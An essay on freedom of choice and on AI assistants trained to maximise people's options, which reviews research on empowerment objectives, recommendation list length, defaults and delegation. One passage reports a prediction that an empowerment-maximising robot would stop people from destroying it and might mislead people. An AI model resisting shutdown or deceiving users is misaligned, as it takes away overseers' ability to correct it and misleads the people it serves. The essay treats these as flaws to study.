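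He replies to Dworkin by comparing choice to the rule of law. A police officer in a country that is building the rule of law may sometimes wish he could suspend it for an afternoon, but the country can still be better off with more of it. Similarly, people can be worse off for having particular options while societies still do well to expand choice.

Schmidt objects to the experiments on choice overload partly because the effect isn't consistent enough across them to outweigh the benefits of choice, and partly because they mostly measure what happens in one sitting. When Barry Schwartz complained that buying jeans had become a day-long project, Schmidt answered that a shopper who finds a slightly better style can buy it again for years, and that a slightly better career is worth a lot of worry at the start. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it assumes that a longer search leads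 to something better, which the experiments can't establish either.

He also argues that presentation affects how much choice people have, because being free to choose an option includes being able to find out that it exists and how to get it. Sorting thirty flats by rent and access would therefore give the renter more choice without adding any flats. On this view, many complaints about long lists are reasons to organise the lists better.

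That point also limits Schmidt's case for long lists. He assumes that every additional option adds something to freedom of choice, and that valuable options add more. But if poor organisation can take choice away, so can adding many misleading listings, even though the list gets longer. He is defending an increase in what people are able to do, which puts him closer to Sen than the slogan "more choice is better" would suggest.

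### Choice and wellbeing across societies

Schwartz suggested that growing choice might help explain why happiness in the United States had stayed flat and depression had risen. Schmidt replies that most other countries, and liberal ones in particular, have reported rising wellbeing over recent decades. Outside the United States, rates of depression were mostly stable before the pandemic, and the American rise may come from changes in how depression is measured. More people now live alone, but the share who say they are lonely does not seem to have grown.

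As positive evidence, he cites a study of 56 countries over time by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and colleagues. They compared a combined measure of happiness and life satisfaction with how much free choice and control people felt they had over their lives, and concluded that the freedom a society allows has a major effect on happiness. A book-length study by Bavetta and colleagues also found a robust correlation between wellbeing and several measures of freedom.

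These results are good evidence against the claim that free societies make people miserable, but much weaker evidence about how the number of options affects people. Happy people may feel more in control of their lives whatever their options are. People also tend to feel freer in democratic and tolerant countries, and gaining the freedom to marry whom you like is very different from getting more jams to choose from.

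Income is a closer measure of how much people can choose to buy. Schmidt reports research finding that each doubling of a country's income goes with about the same increase in life satisfaction, even among rich countries. This counts against there being a level beyond which extra income does nothing, but it also implies that a fixed sum adds less satisfaction as income rises. If the pattern held for individuals, raising an income from £10,000 to £11,000 would add nearly ten times as much satisfaction as raising one from £100,000 to £101,000. A defender of the weakest Sufficiency View could accept this and say that well-off people's next options are worth too little to justify giving up other goods.

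Schmidt's other arguments concern the future. When Dworkin's essay appeared in 1982, a typical northern European had a shorter life expectancy than today, the economy produced 40 to 45 percent less per person, and social norms were far less open to gay relationships. If someone had said then that people had enough choice, we would now think they were wrong, and Schmidt expects future generations to think the same of us. The comparison is persuasive, but largely because of particular gains, such as better health and the freedom to love openly. Someone who believes we have enough choice in general could still welcome those gains for their own sake. Schmidt's best answer is that nobody knows in advance which new options will bring such gains.

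Schmidt also cites a study in which people, asked at random moments, wanted to skip to the end of what they were doing for about 40 percent of their day. They wanted to skip work 69 percent of the time and housework about half the time. He hopes innovations will free people from such tasks and leave them more time for things they care about. But many people would also skip comparing heating suppliers, and adding decisions like that can use up the time saved.

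### Judging one addition

Schmidt's police analogy suggests that a few harmful options don't show that a society has too much choice. By the same reasoning, a society's success with more choice doesn't show that any particular option is good for the people who get it. More choice in a country can benefit everyone even if many of the added options are useless. Schmidt's example is the fiftieth brand of bottled water, which seems to add no value and lead to no further options. Affordable housing, by contrast, can give people access to better jobs, a social life and room to raise children.

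Dworkin and Sen have established that adding a single option can make someone worse off, but they don't estimate how often this happens. Their arguments can't show that a society should stop expanding choice, or that any particular amount of choice is enough. Wall comes closest to a test for a single option. In the example of Henry, Wall considers whether the option would interest Henry, lead him astray or interfere with his decisions. Applying this test requires knowing a lot about Henry, and Wall deliberately offers no formula.

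The renter needs to be able to pay the deposit, reach the front door and still get to her father's in the evening. If none of the first thirty flats meets these needs and the thirty-first does, it adds a great deal to her capability. If twenty already meet them and the new one is much like those, it adds little now, though it might matter if her work moves or her father's health changes. That possibility is a reason to keep the flat available to her, but a much weaker reason to make her read about it today.

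## AI assistants trained to maximise a person's options

An assistant that knew what the renter wanted could look for it, but usually it has to guess. Some researchers have tried to avoid guessing by training assistants to expand a person's options, whatever she turns out to want.

### Helping without knowing the goal

The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant watches what someone does, infers her likely goal and helps her achieve it. Vivek Myers and colleagues explain in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) that this is difficult because people act in ways that don't serve their goals, don't always know what their goals are, and change their minds. An assistant that guesses slightly wrong may then work hard towards something the person doesn't want.

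Developers can also train assistants on users' approval. But according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, training for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's control over their lives in the long term. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support that control, found signs that training them to follow instructions also conflicts with supporting it.

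### Empowerment and the cardinality rule

Most of this work builds on empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel. A person puts in an action, and a later state of the world comes out. Her empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines in bits:

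E = the largest I(A; S) over all ways of choosing actions.

Here A is her action, S is the later state, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, which measures how much someone would learn about the action by seeing only the state.

When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states a person can bring about, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. With 8 reachable states she has 3 bits, and with 16 she has 4. More states always mean more bits, so empowerment ranks option sets in the same order as the cardinality rule. A single option gives zero bits, in line with Pattanaik and Xu's no-choice axiom.

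Empowerment counts results rather than actions, so two keys to the same flat count as one option. It also counts only results the person can control. If the council allocates eight flats by lottery, a renter could end up in any of them, but she has no empowerment because nothing she does affects which one she gets.

Because the score is logarithmic, each new option adds less than the one before. A second flat adds a whole bit, while a thirty-first adds less than 0.05 bits, so an assistant with other useful things to do would soon stop looking for flats. But a longer list never lowers the score, because the formula uses the best way of choosing actions, and a new action can always be left unused. Empowerment therefore satisfies monotonicity.

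Most of the objections to counting therefore apply here too. Near-duplicates and worthless options count in full, and the total depends on how finely we describe the states. A lease the renter can't understand counts as much as one she can, because the formula assumes she will use her options in whatever way gives her the most influence. It also leaves out the effort of reading the list.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that such an assistant may reject an interface that lets people achieve every goal they might have in favour of one that gives them wide influence over things irrelevant to those goals. For example, a panel that sets the hall light to any of sixteen colours gives 4 bits of empowerment, while a choice of eight flats gives only 3.

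### From open doors to actual behaviour

Yuqing Du and colleagues used the idea to help real people in *AvE* (2020), which they believed was a first. In one illustration, a robot that doesn't know where someone is going opens doors so that she can reach more places. Empowerment takes a lot of computing, so they approximated it by simulating the person moving at random and measuring the variance of where she ended up. Their method couldn't beat a helper that knew the person's goal.

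Variance treats near-duplicates better than counting does, but it can fall when someone gains an option. If a person is equally likely to end up at either end of a 10-kilometre road, the variance of her position is 25 square kilometres. If she is equally likely to end up at either end or halfway along, it falls to about 17. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) and trained an agent to maximise the number of choices open to another agent.

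Myers and colleagues instead measured how much people's actual actions influence what happens, which they call effective empowerment. They trained assistants to maximise it in simple grid worlds and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They proved that, over a long enough period, higher effective empowerment raises the minimum average success people are guaranteed. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Foster's result about counting options relied on a similar assumption, which is rarely true because we usually know something about what people want.

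Adding a cellar nobody would take doesn't raise effective empowerment, but the measure can also fall when people's options improve. Suppose half of renters take the canal flat and half take the station flat, and the assistant can't tell which kind of renter it is helping. Effective empowerment is then 1 bit. If a penthouse that everyone prefers becomes available, all the renters take it, and effective empowerment falls to zero. Pattanaik and Xu's simple count of reasonable choices had the same problem. Effective empowerment also counts confused choices in full, so a renter who signs leases at random because she can't understand them is scored as having a great deal of influence over where she lives.

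### Writing the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then write a long passage based on a wrong assumption, and the programmer has to find and fix the mistakes. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop before that happens.

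The training method cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates how predictable the rest of the program was from the part before the cut. The assistant is trained to suggest the longest stretch of code after the cut whose overall probability stays above a threshold, and then stop. The method needs no ratings from users.

The reasoning is that a programmer has little influence over the result while typing predictable code. If the assistant types it, she sooner reaches a point where the program could go several ways and she decides which. An assistant for renters could do the same by filling in the name, income and references on an application form, and stopping at the question of how long a lease the renter wants. The renter would then be able to apply for more flats in an evening, though the assistant wouldn't have added any to her list.

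The researchers first tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with another language model acting as the programmer. On average, Empower nearly tripled the success rate of a baseline they had trained on ordinary continuations. They also scored the assistants with a penalty for the programmer's reading and writing. A correct program lost about 10 percent of its score if the programmer had to read 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of suggestions, and about 39 percent if the programmer had to write 1,000 tokens. Empower did best on this score too, although its training included no such penalty.

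They then asked 18 people to work on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One had been trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
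| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using Empower more. Judging from the study's averages, each person saw about 9,000 characters of suggestions from Empower and 27,000 from the other assistant, but accepted about 17 of Empower's suggestions and 21 of the other assistant's. People would have rejected most of the text that Empower left out. The study can't show whether participants liked Empower because it left decisions to them or because it interrupted them less.

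Predictability is also an imperfect guide to which decisions matter. The assistant may stop at a choice between near-duplicates, such as naming a variable "total" or "sum", because it can't predict which the programmer would pick, though hardly anyone cares. It will also make an important decision for the user if nearly everyone makes it the same way, so the few who would have chosen differently have to notice and reject the suggestion.

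Routine work can also be valuable to the person doing it. Someone learning to program, for example, needs to write even predictable code themselves. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that the models it tested scored relatively low on supporting users' agency and thinking, and notes that an assistant can complete a task while taking over reasoning the user needed to do.

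### Counting the goals a person can achieve

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham replaced the count of states with a count of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed the measure, and they revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The assistant starts with a long list of goals that a person might have. For each goal, it estimates the probability C that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for the mistakes people make. Goals that take longer to achieve count for less. Her power is then

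log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all the goals,

where ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that determines how much reliability matters. They suggest setting it to 2. Someone who can achieve any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power, the same as her empowerment. But someone who could achieve each of four goals only half the time has none, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Because the measure accounts for mistakes in choosing, a shorter list can score higher. Suppose each of k flats would satisfy a different goal, and a renter picks the one she wants with probability R/(R + k − 1), where a higher R means she chooses more reliably. The best list length is then (R − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is six flats if R is 7 and ζ is 2.

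| Flats on the list | Empowerment in bits | Chance she picks the right flat | Heitzig and Potham's measure in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 78% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 58% | 1.03 |
| 30 | 4.91 | 19% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 7% | −1.20 |

Even with the recommended six flats, she picks the wrong one 42 percent of the time. If she chose more reliably, the recommended list would grow until she was again wrong nearly half the time. Raising ζ from 2 to 3 shortens the best list to three flats, and she then picks the right one 78 percent of the time. The length of the list therefore depends heavily on ζ, which the designers choose. The model also assumes that she is as likely to choose the cellar by mistake as a flat that nearly suits her. It counts mistakes but not effort, so a renter who spent a whole evening making sure she picked the right flat would appear no worse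 off unless the delay itself counted against her.

Near-duplicates are still a problem, because someone has to write the list of goals. If the list treats living behind a red door and living behind a blue door as separate goals, both count. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, which avoids the need for a separate list but brings back the problem of how finely to describe the states.

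Worthless options can also count towards a person's power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can give someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill increases her power at first, because being in a coma is one of the goals on the list. The robot usually withholds it, but only because someone in a coma can't pursue other goals later. If she could otherwise achieve about 100 goals, it provides the pill only if the chance of her taking it at each step is below about one in a million. This result is sensible, but the same reasoning counts against any permanent commitment that closes off other goals, such as marriage.

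They tested the measure in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without guessing where she wanted to go. Like Empower, the robot increased what she could do without giving her a longer list of options to read.

Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behaviour. The robot would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also mislead people about one another if this helped them achieve more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

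The table compares how the objectives treat an option that adds little or that the person can't use well.

| Objective | Near-duplicates | Worthless options | Options she can't understand | Decision costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Count in full | Count in full | Count in full | Ignored |
| Variance of end points | Add little | Count if far from the others | Count if random moves reach them | Ignored |
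| Effective empowerment | Count if people choose both | Don't count if nobody chooses them | Count if she chooses them anyway | Ignored |
| Empower | Assistant may stop for a trivial choice | Training doesn't reward adding them | Assistant may write code she can't follow | Not in the training, though people had less to read |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | Count if the goals list separates them | Count if the goals list includes them | Count less if she is likely to misuse them | Counts mistakes and delay, but not effort |

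### Effects on bystanders

An assistant that gives one person more options can leave other people with fewer. The renter's assistant could keep her options open by booking every viewing at a dozen flats, which would leave none for anyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms.

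They studied the problem in 400 randomly generated grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes into or out of people's way. In each, they trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

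| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could have been due to chance, but those in the last two were far too large for that. The assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, probably because they treated his movements as interference. The assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze him because they already expected him to move at random. So the risk to bystanders comes from serving only one person, and in these experiments it was smaller when the assistant maximised that person's options than when it inferred their goal.

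The rates include both active harm and failure to help. In some worlds, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal and stayed there. In others, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box that the assistant never moved. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed him by accident, so leaving him there counted as reducing his empowerment.

Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original objective had harmed the bystander, the combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, users achieved significantly fewer of their goals.

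Maximising the sum of people's power can also mean taking away all of the bystander's. If he loses his only bit and the user gains 1.1 bits, the sum goes up. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by giving each person a penalty of 2^(−I), where I is that person's power in bits, and minimising the total penalty. If the user and the bystander each have 1 bit, the total penalty is ½ + ½ = 1. If the bystander falls to zero bits, his penalty alone is 1, so the total stays above 1 however much the user gains. Gains to two or more other people could still offset his loss, unless the designers choose a steeper penalty.

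Either approach requires the assistant to know a good deal about people it doesn't serve. It has to know what every bystander can do to add up empowerment, and it also needs a list of the goals bystanders might have to use Heitzig and Potham's penalties. A renter's assistant may know nothing about the other people who wanted to view the flat.

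## How an assistant should present options and set defaults

Whatever goal its developers trained it to pursue, an assistant helping a renter has four separate tasks: finding flats, choosing which to show her, ordering those, and acting for her unless she says otherwise. Extra options are least likely to harm her at the search stage, because a wider search takes her no extra effort. The effort of deciding begins with the shortlist, meaning the flats the assistant shows her. Their order affects which ones she reads about carefully, and acting without asking can commit her to a flat she has never read about.

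A wider search can leave people worse off if the assistant handles long lists badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested AI agents that chose among simulated businesses for their customers, and varied how many search results the agents received. Customers did worse as the number of results rose. In one set of tests, the value they got fell by 44 percent with GPT-5, set to do very little reasoning, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. Newer models may well do better, but developers should check that a wider search actually improves the shortlist.

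### Explaining more or searching more

A renter can get a shorter list by telling the assistant more about what she wants, but explaining takes effort too. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this trade-off. It represents her ideal flat and every available flat as arrows of length 1, in a space with one dimension for each feature she cares about. A flat is worth 1 if its arrow points the same way as her ideal flat's and 0 if the two are at right angles.

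She sends the assistant a message, which can be vague or precise. The assistant works out what she probably wants, picks n flats on that basis and shows them to her, and she takes the best one. She ends up with

value of the best flat − c × information in her message − s × log n.

Here c and s measure how difficult explaining and searching are, and the information in her message measures how much it changed the assistant's beliefs about her.

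When someone asks an assistant for a list of flats, each preference she leaves unstated multiplies the number of flats the list has to cover. Suppose she hasn't said whether she wants somewhere quiet or lively, furnished or unfurnished, old or new. Covering every combination takes eight flats. If she answers one question, four will do. The question is worth asking if answering it takes less effort than looking through four extra flats.

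How much a user should explain before choosing from a list depends on how the assistant picks its suggestions. A language model tends to sample them at random from its estimate of what she might want. With such an assistant, she should usually explain part of what she wants and then choose from several suggestions. If explaining is hard enough, as it is for someone window shopping, she should say nothing and browse. Dong and colleagues also consider an assistant that deliberately leans further towards what she said. With that assistant, when many features matter, she should either explain thoroughly and take a single recommendation or explain nothing and browse a long list, whichever takes less effort.

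The model is less useful for deciding how long the list should be. With fifteen features and levels of effort that Dong and colleagues consider plausible, their formula gives about nine recommendations (the paper states fifteen). But the result is extremely sensitive to s, the effort of searching. For a renter who explains nothing, the same approximation gives eight flats if s is 0.1 and 135 if s is 0.05. In the model, total search effort rises with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from fifty flats to a hundred adds no more effort than going from one to two. This might suit a well-sorted page on which she can dismiss half the flats at a glance. When every flat took a separate viewing, cutting the effort of each viewing to a quarter raised the best number only from six to thirteen.

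### What people do with short and long lists

The largest recent experiment on the question found that an even lower number worked best, two products in total. Long, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems*, varied how many products a Chinese online retailer recommended to 1.6 million shoppers. As the number increased, the chance that a shopper bought any of them rose and then fell. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, the retailer was Alibaba and the experiment ran for two months in 2020. If a shopper asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes, an automatic message showed them that product again, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones.

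Up to 64 percent of the fall in purchases came from people who clicked on nothing, so the longer messages put many people off before they had compared anything. The fall was larger for expensive products and during the working week, and smaller for clothes.

These shoppers hadn't asked for recommendations, and they already had a product in mind. A renter who has asked for flats is likely to want more than two. Long and colleagues measured purchases, which matter most to the retailer, but some of the people who bought nothing may have been better off. The experiment is a good reason to keep unrequested messages very short, but it is much weaker evidence about what an assistant should show someone who has asked for help.

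*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises several smaller studies that measured how people felt. Users of a film recommender found it harder to choose from longer lists, which cancelled out the extra satisfaction they would otherwise have brought. A small set of varied films satisfied users about as well as a long list and took less effort to choose from. In a holiday recommender, highlighting three options instead of one made people more likely to accept a recommendation but did not change how well they chose.

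*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports that people in a pilot study felt overwhelmed by six items, so the researchers showed four in the main study and revealed pictures and full details only when someone clicked. They didn't test four against six.

So three or four varied options seem a sensible starting point, particularly for someone new to the city who doesn't yet know what she wants. Nobody has shown that this is the right number for flats. To find out, developers should test real people, because the language models that often stand in for users don't get tired. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, found that existing simulated shoppers were as likely to accept a recommendation under severe overload as without it, and sometimes more likely. They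 built one that hesitates, but they based its hesitation on the 2015 review of choice overload, so it isn't independent evidence of how often real people are overwhelmed.

### Whether the assistant ranks flats as she does

A short list is useful only if the assistant picked it well. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) ask what someone can learn about an assistant's preferences from its recommendations alone. This is difficult because the assistant may misread the list it chooses from, overlooking a flat or recommending one that isn't there. In their model, the assistant replaces the list S with its own reading, I(S), and recommends whatever it ranks highest in I(S).

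Kops and Tsakas assume that if an assistant reads an option in one list, it also reads that option in any longer list that contains the first. Its recommendations then reveal part of its ranking. Suppose it recommends the garden flat from a list of the garden and station flats, and switches to the canal flat when that joins the list. It must have read the garden flat both times, so it ranks the canal flat higher. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations could have come from a single ranking exactly when such inferences never form a cycle.

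An assistant can pass this test and recommend flats the renter likes without sharing her preferences. Suppose she ranks the canal flat first, the garden flat second and the station flat last. The assistant recommends the canal flat whenever it is on the list and the garden flat otherwise, even when she asks only about the station flat. She likes every recommendation at least as much as anything on the list, so she has no reason to complain. But she can't tell where the assistant ranks the station flat. It may rank that flat last, or it may rank it first and wrongly believe it has been let. In the second case, correcting the mistake would make the recommendations worse for her.

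The recommendations reveal the whole ranking only if they meet stricter conditions. One is that the assistant gives a different answer for each list with a single flat, which fails here because it recommends the garden flat for two of them. If it met that condition, always recommended something from the list, and never picked the canal flat over the garden flat on one list and the reverse on another, the renter could tell from its recommendations that it had read the lists correctly. She could then compare its ranking with her own.

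Few renters would do this, because comparing thirty flats two at a time takes 435 requests. The theory also assumes that the assistant always gives the same answer to the same list, but *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) notes that the brands a language model suggests, and their order, can change when someone repeats a question. A developer could run the comparisons many times and average the results. A renter could more realistically do a spot check by adding a flat she knows she would prefer and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

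### What changes when an agent chooses

An assistant that chooses for people can also change how varied their choices are. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices with those of AI agents in two studies. They measured distinctiveness (how unpopular the chosen items were with everyone else) and diversity (how varied each person's own choices were).

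The first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, GPT-4o made up to fifty choices between two pages that the user followed. A generic agent knew nothing about the user, while a personalised one knew their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates. As a baseline, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

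In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, and did the same for books and podcasts. A generic agent and a personalised one then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues. The personalised agent had a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT.

The table compares the agents' choices with the baseline in the first study and with people's own choices in the second. The figures are standardised effect sizes, like those for choice overload, and a minus sign means the agents' choices were less distinctive or less diverse.

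| | Distinctiveness | Spread across categories | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, generic agent | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Study 1, personalised agent | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Study 2, generic agent | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Study 2, personalised agent | +0.74 | No significant difference | −0.18 |

In the first study, psychological diversity meant variety in the personalities of the pages' followers. In the second, it meant how much the computer-generated numerical summaries of the items differed.

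According to the paper's subtitle, AI agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity, and the personalised agent did reduce both in the first study. The second study is a better guide to delegation because it used choices people had just made themselves. In that study, the generic agent chose more popular items than people did but a more diverse range, while the personalised agent chose more distinctive items but a less diverse range. By far the largest effect was the generic agent's tendency to choose popular items. With films, that only makes people's tastes more alike, but with flats, thousands of renters would end up competing for the same few.

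Matz and colleagues also found that the agents' choices became less distinctive and less diverse when they picked items one at a time rather than together, and when they relied on the person's earlier choices of the same kind. An assistant does both if it learns from the flats a renter has clicked on and suggests new ones one at a time. It would do better to pick four flats together and include one unlike those she has clicked on.

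The order of the options mattered much less. People in the second study saw the catalogue in random order, in an order chosen by a generic model, or in a personalised order, and the order made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse their choices were. But they were browsing for pleasure and picking a dozen items. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* cites earlier research in which shoppers concentrated on the top of a sorted list. A renter choosing one flat on her lunch break is probably more like those shoppers, so the assistant should tell her how it sorted the list.

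### If the user says nothing

A default can decide the outcome for anyone who doesn't respond. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and found an average effect of 0.68, which is large for something so easy to change. Results varied widely, and published studies probably exaggerate the average. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a bigger collection of studies on nudges, which are ways of influencing choices without forbidding anything. Correcting for selective publication cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. That collection included reminders and labels as well as defaults, so 0.04 isn't an estimate for defaults, but it suggests that 0.68 is too high, although we can't tell from it by how much.

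Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons why defaults work. If an assistant fills in a twelve-month lease on a renter's application, she may leave it because changing it takes effort, because she assumes the assistant is recommending it, or because she has come to think of the twelve months as hers, so a shorter lease feels like a loss. If the reason is effort, a "change" button beside the lease length would mostly solve the problem. If she is taking it as advice, the assistant should fill in twelve months only if it has grounds to think that length suits her.

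Whether the assistant should ask or fill in a default depends on how often the default would be wrong and how much that would matter. On the earlier scale, where viewing a flat counted as a loss of 0.02, suppose that answering a question counts as a loss of 0.005. Suppose also that one renter in ten wants a lease that isn't the default twelve months, half of those won't notice what the form says, and the wrong length is a loss of 0.2. The average loss from filling in twelve months without asking is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, twice the loss from asking. A mistake about the best time to phone might be a loss of only 0.02. At the same error rates, the average loss is 0.001, so the assistant should fill in the time without asking.

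Cass Sunstein's *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) reaches similar conclusions without the arithmetic. Defaults are best when the subject is technical or dull and most people want the same thing. Asking is better when people's needs differ, when they would learn something useful by deciding, or when whoever sets the default is poorly informed or has interests of their own. But Sunstein points out that making people choose can be paternalistic, because some of them have decided they would rather not. His compromise is to ask people whether they want to choose or accept the default. An assistant can do this in a sentence: "I can pick the broadband for you, or show you three deals."

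Asking the user at the right moments can improve results, though it takes time. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built *Morae*, an agent that operates websites for blind and low-vision people. In their preliminary study, a user asked an existing agent for the cheapest sparkling water. It picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings. Morae pauses at such points and describes the options. Ten people tried it alongside two agents that ask less often, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source TaxyAI.

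| Average per person | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent completing tasks | 129 | 87 | 56 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, but in a separate test, about 40 percent of its pauses were unnecessary, and it missed about 30 percent of the points where it should have paused. One participant said they would be happy for the agent to carry on without them but thought others might want more pauses, and suggested letting each user choose how often it pauses.

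Asking users about everything is worse than asking selectively. *Why Bother Me Again?* summarises studies in which people who had to approve each action found that an agent took more effort to use, and trusted it no more. People trusted an agent that wrote messages in a group chat more when it asked them to approve only the sensitive ones than when it asked about every message. People using search systems were most satisfied when they had answered a useful question, but a poor question was worse than none.

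An article from Bocconi University argues that assistants steer people through the questions they ask as well as the options they show, which is very helpful if the assistant serves the user's interests and less so if advertisers fund the assistant. If the assistant first asks a renter whether she wants a gym, she may end up paying for one she had never thought about.

Assistants have so far been poor at learning how much each person likes to be asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* tested four ways of giving assistants a memory, using simulated users whose preferences emerged over 99 sessions. The systems that searched past conversations did no better at choosing the right behaviour than an assistant with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but the assistant then applied preferences in the wrong context, for example by treating personal matters like work. Until this improves, a visible setting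 for how often to ask seems safer than having the assistant guess.

### Choices that people have reason to make themselves

Some choices matter to people apart from the result, so saving effort isn't the only consideration. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential account of why in *The Significance of Choice* (1988) and *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He distinguishes three kinds of value, which in the later book he calls instrumental, representative and symbolic.

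Choice has instrumental value when it makes people more likely to get what they will enjoy. Scanlon's example is a restaurant, where it is usually good for a diner's meal to depend on what she picks from the menu. But the value of choosing depends on what she knows, and she might do better to let a friend order if she has never tried the cuisine.

A choice has representative value when its result is supposed to express the chooser's own thoughts and feelings. A present for a husband or wife is the clearest case. Even if an expert would have found something better, part of the present's meaning comes from who picked it.

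A choice has symbolic value when, as with Walker's patient, being denied it would suggest that the person isn't competent to decide.

Better assistants weaken only the first of these reasons. If an assistant could predict exactly which flat the renter would like most, it would no longer need her choice as a guide to her tastes. But even if it could predict equally well which scarf her sister would like, a scarf it picked would not be a present the renter had chosen. An assistant can remind her of the birthday, find shops that deliver on time and rule out anything over her budget. If it also picks the scarf, writes the card and sends both, she has put less thought into the present than the card implies.

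Representative value also helps distinguish between decisions that involve similar amounts of money. Most people would let an assistant pick an insurance policy, but not the music for a parent's funeral, even if the music cost less. People also differ in which choices they want to make themselves. A keen cook may want to choose every onion, and someone who hates shopping may feel that a present from a wish list is sincere. So each user should be able to choose which decisions to delegate, even when most people would choose differently.

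Choosing a home usually has all three kinds of value. The renter's reaction when she walks through the door gives her information the assistant doesn't have, her choice may reflect how she wants to live, and adults in her society expect to choose where they live. If she is moving in with a partner, choosing together may matter to them as much as which flat they get. The assistant can do nearly all the searching and still leave the final choice to her.

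### Hiding options for someone's own good

Suppose the assistant hides a flat from the renter because it is confident that she would choose badly if she saw it. Even if it is right and she gets a better home, a Kantian would still object. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that we must never treat people merely as means, and that a lying promise does this because the person deceived cannot agree to what is happening. The renter can't agree to a filter she doesn't know about either, because the assistant is steering her while withholding the facts she would need to object. The objection holds even if the assistant means well and she would have ended up in the same flat anyway.

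Leaving options out of a shortlist is objectionable when the person reasonably believes that she has seen everything, or that the options were chosen differently from how they really were. An objection to all omissions would rule out shortlists altogether, since every shortlist leaves something out. A bookseller who recommends three novels hasn't deceived anyone, because the customer can see the other shelves.

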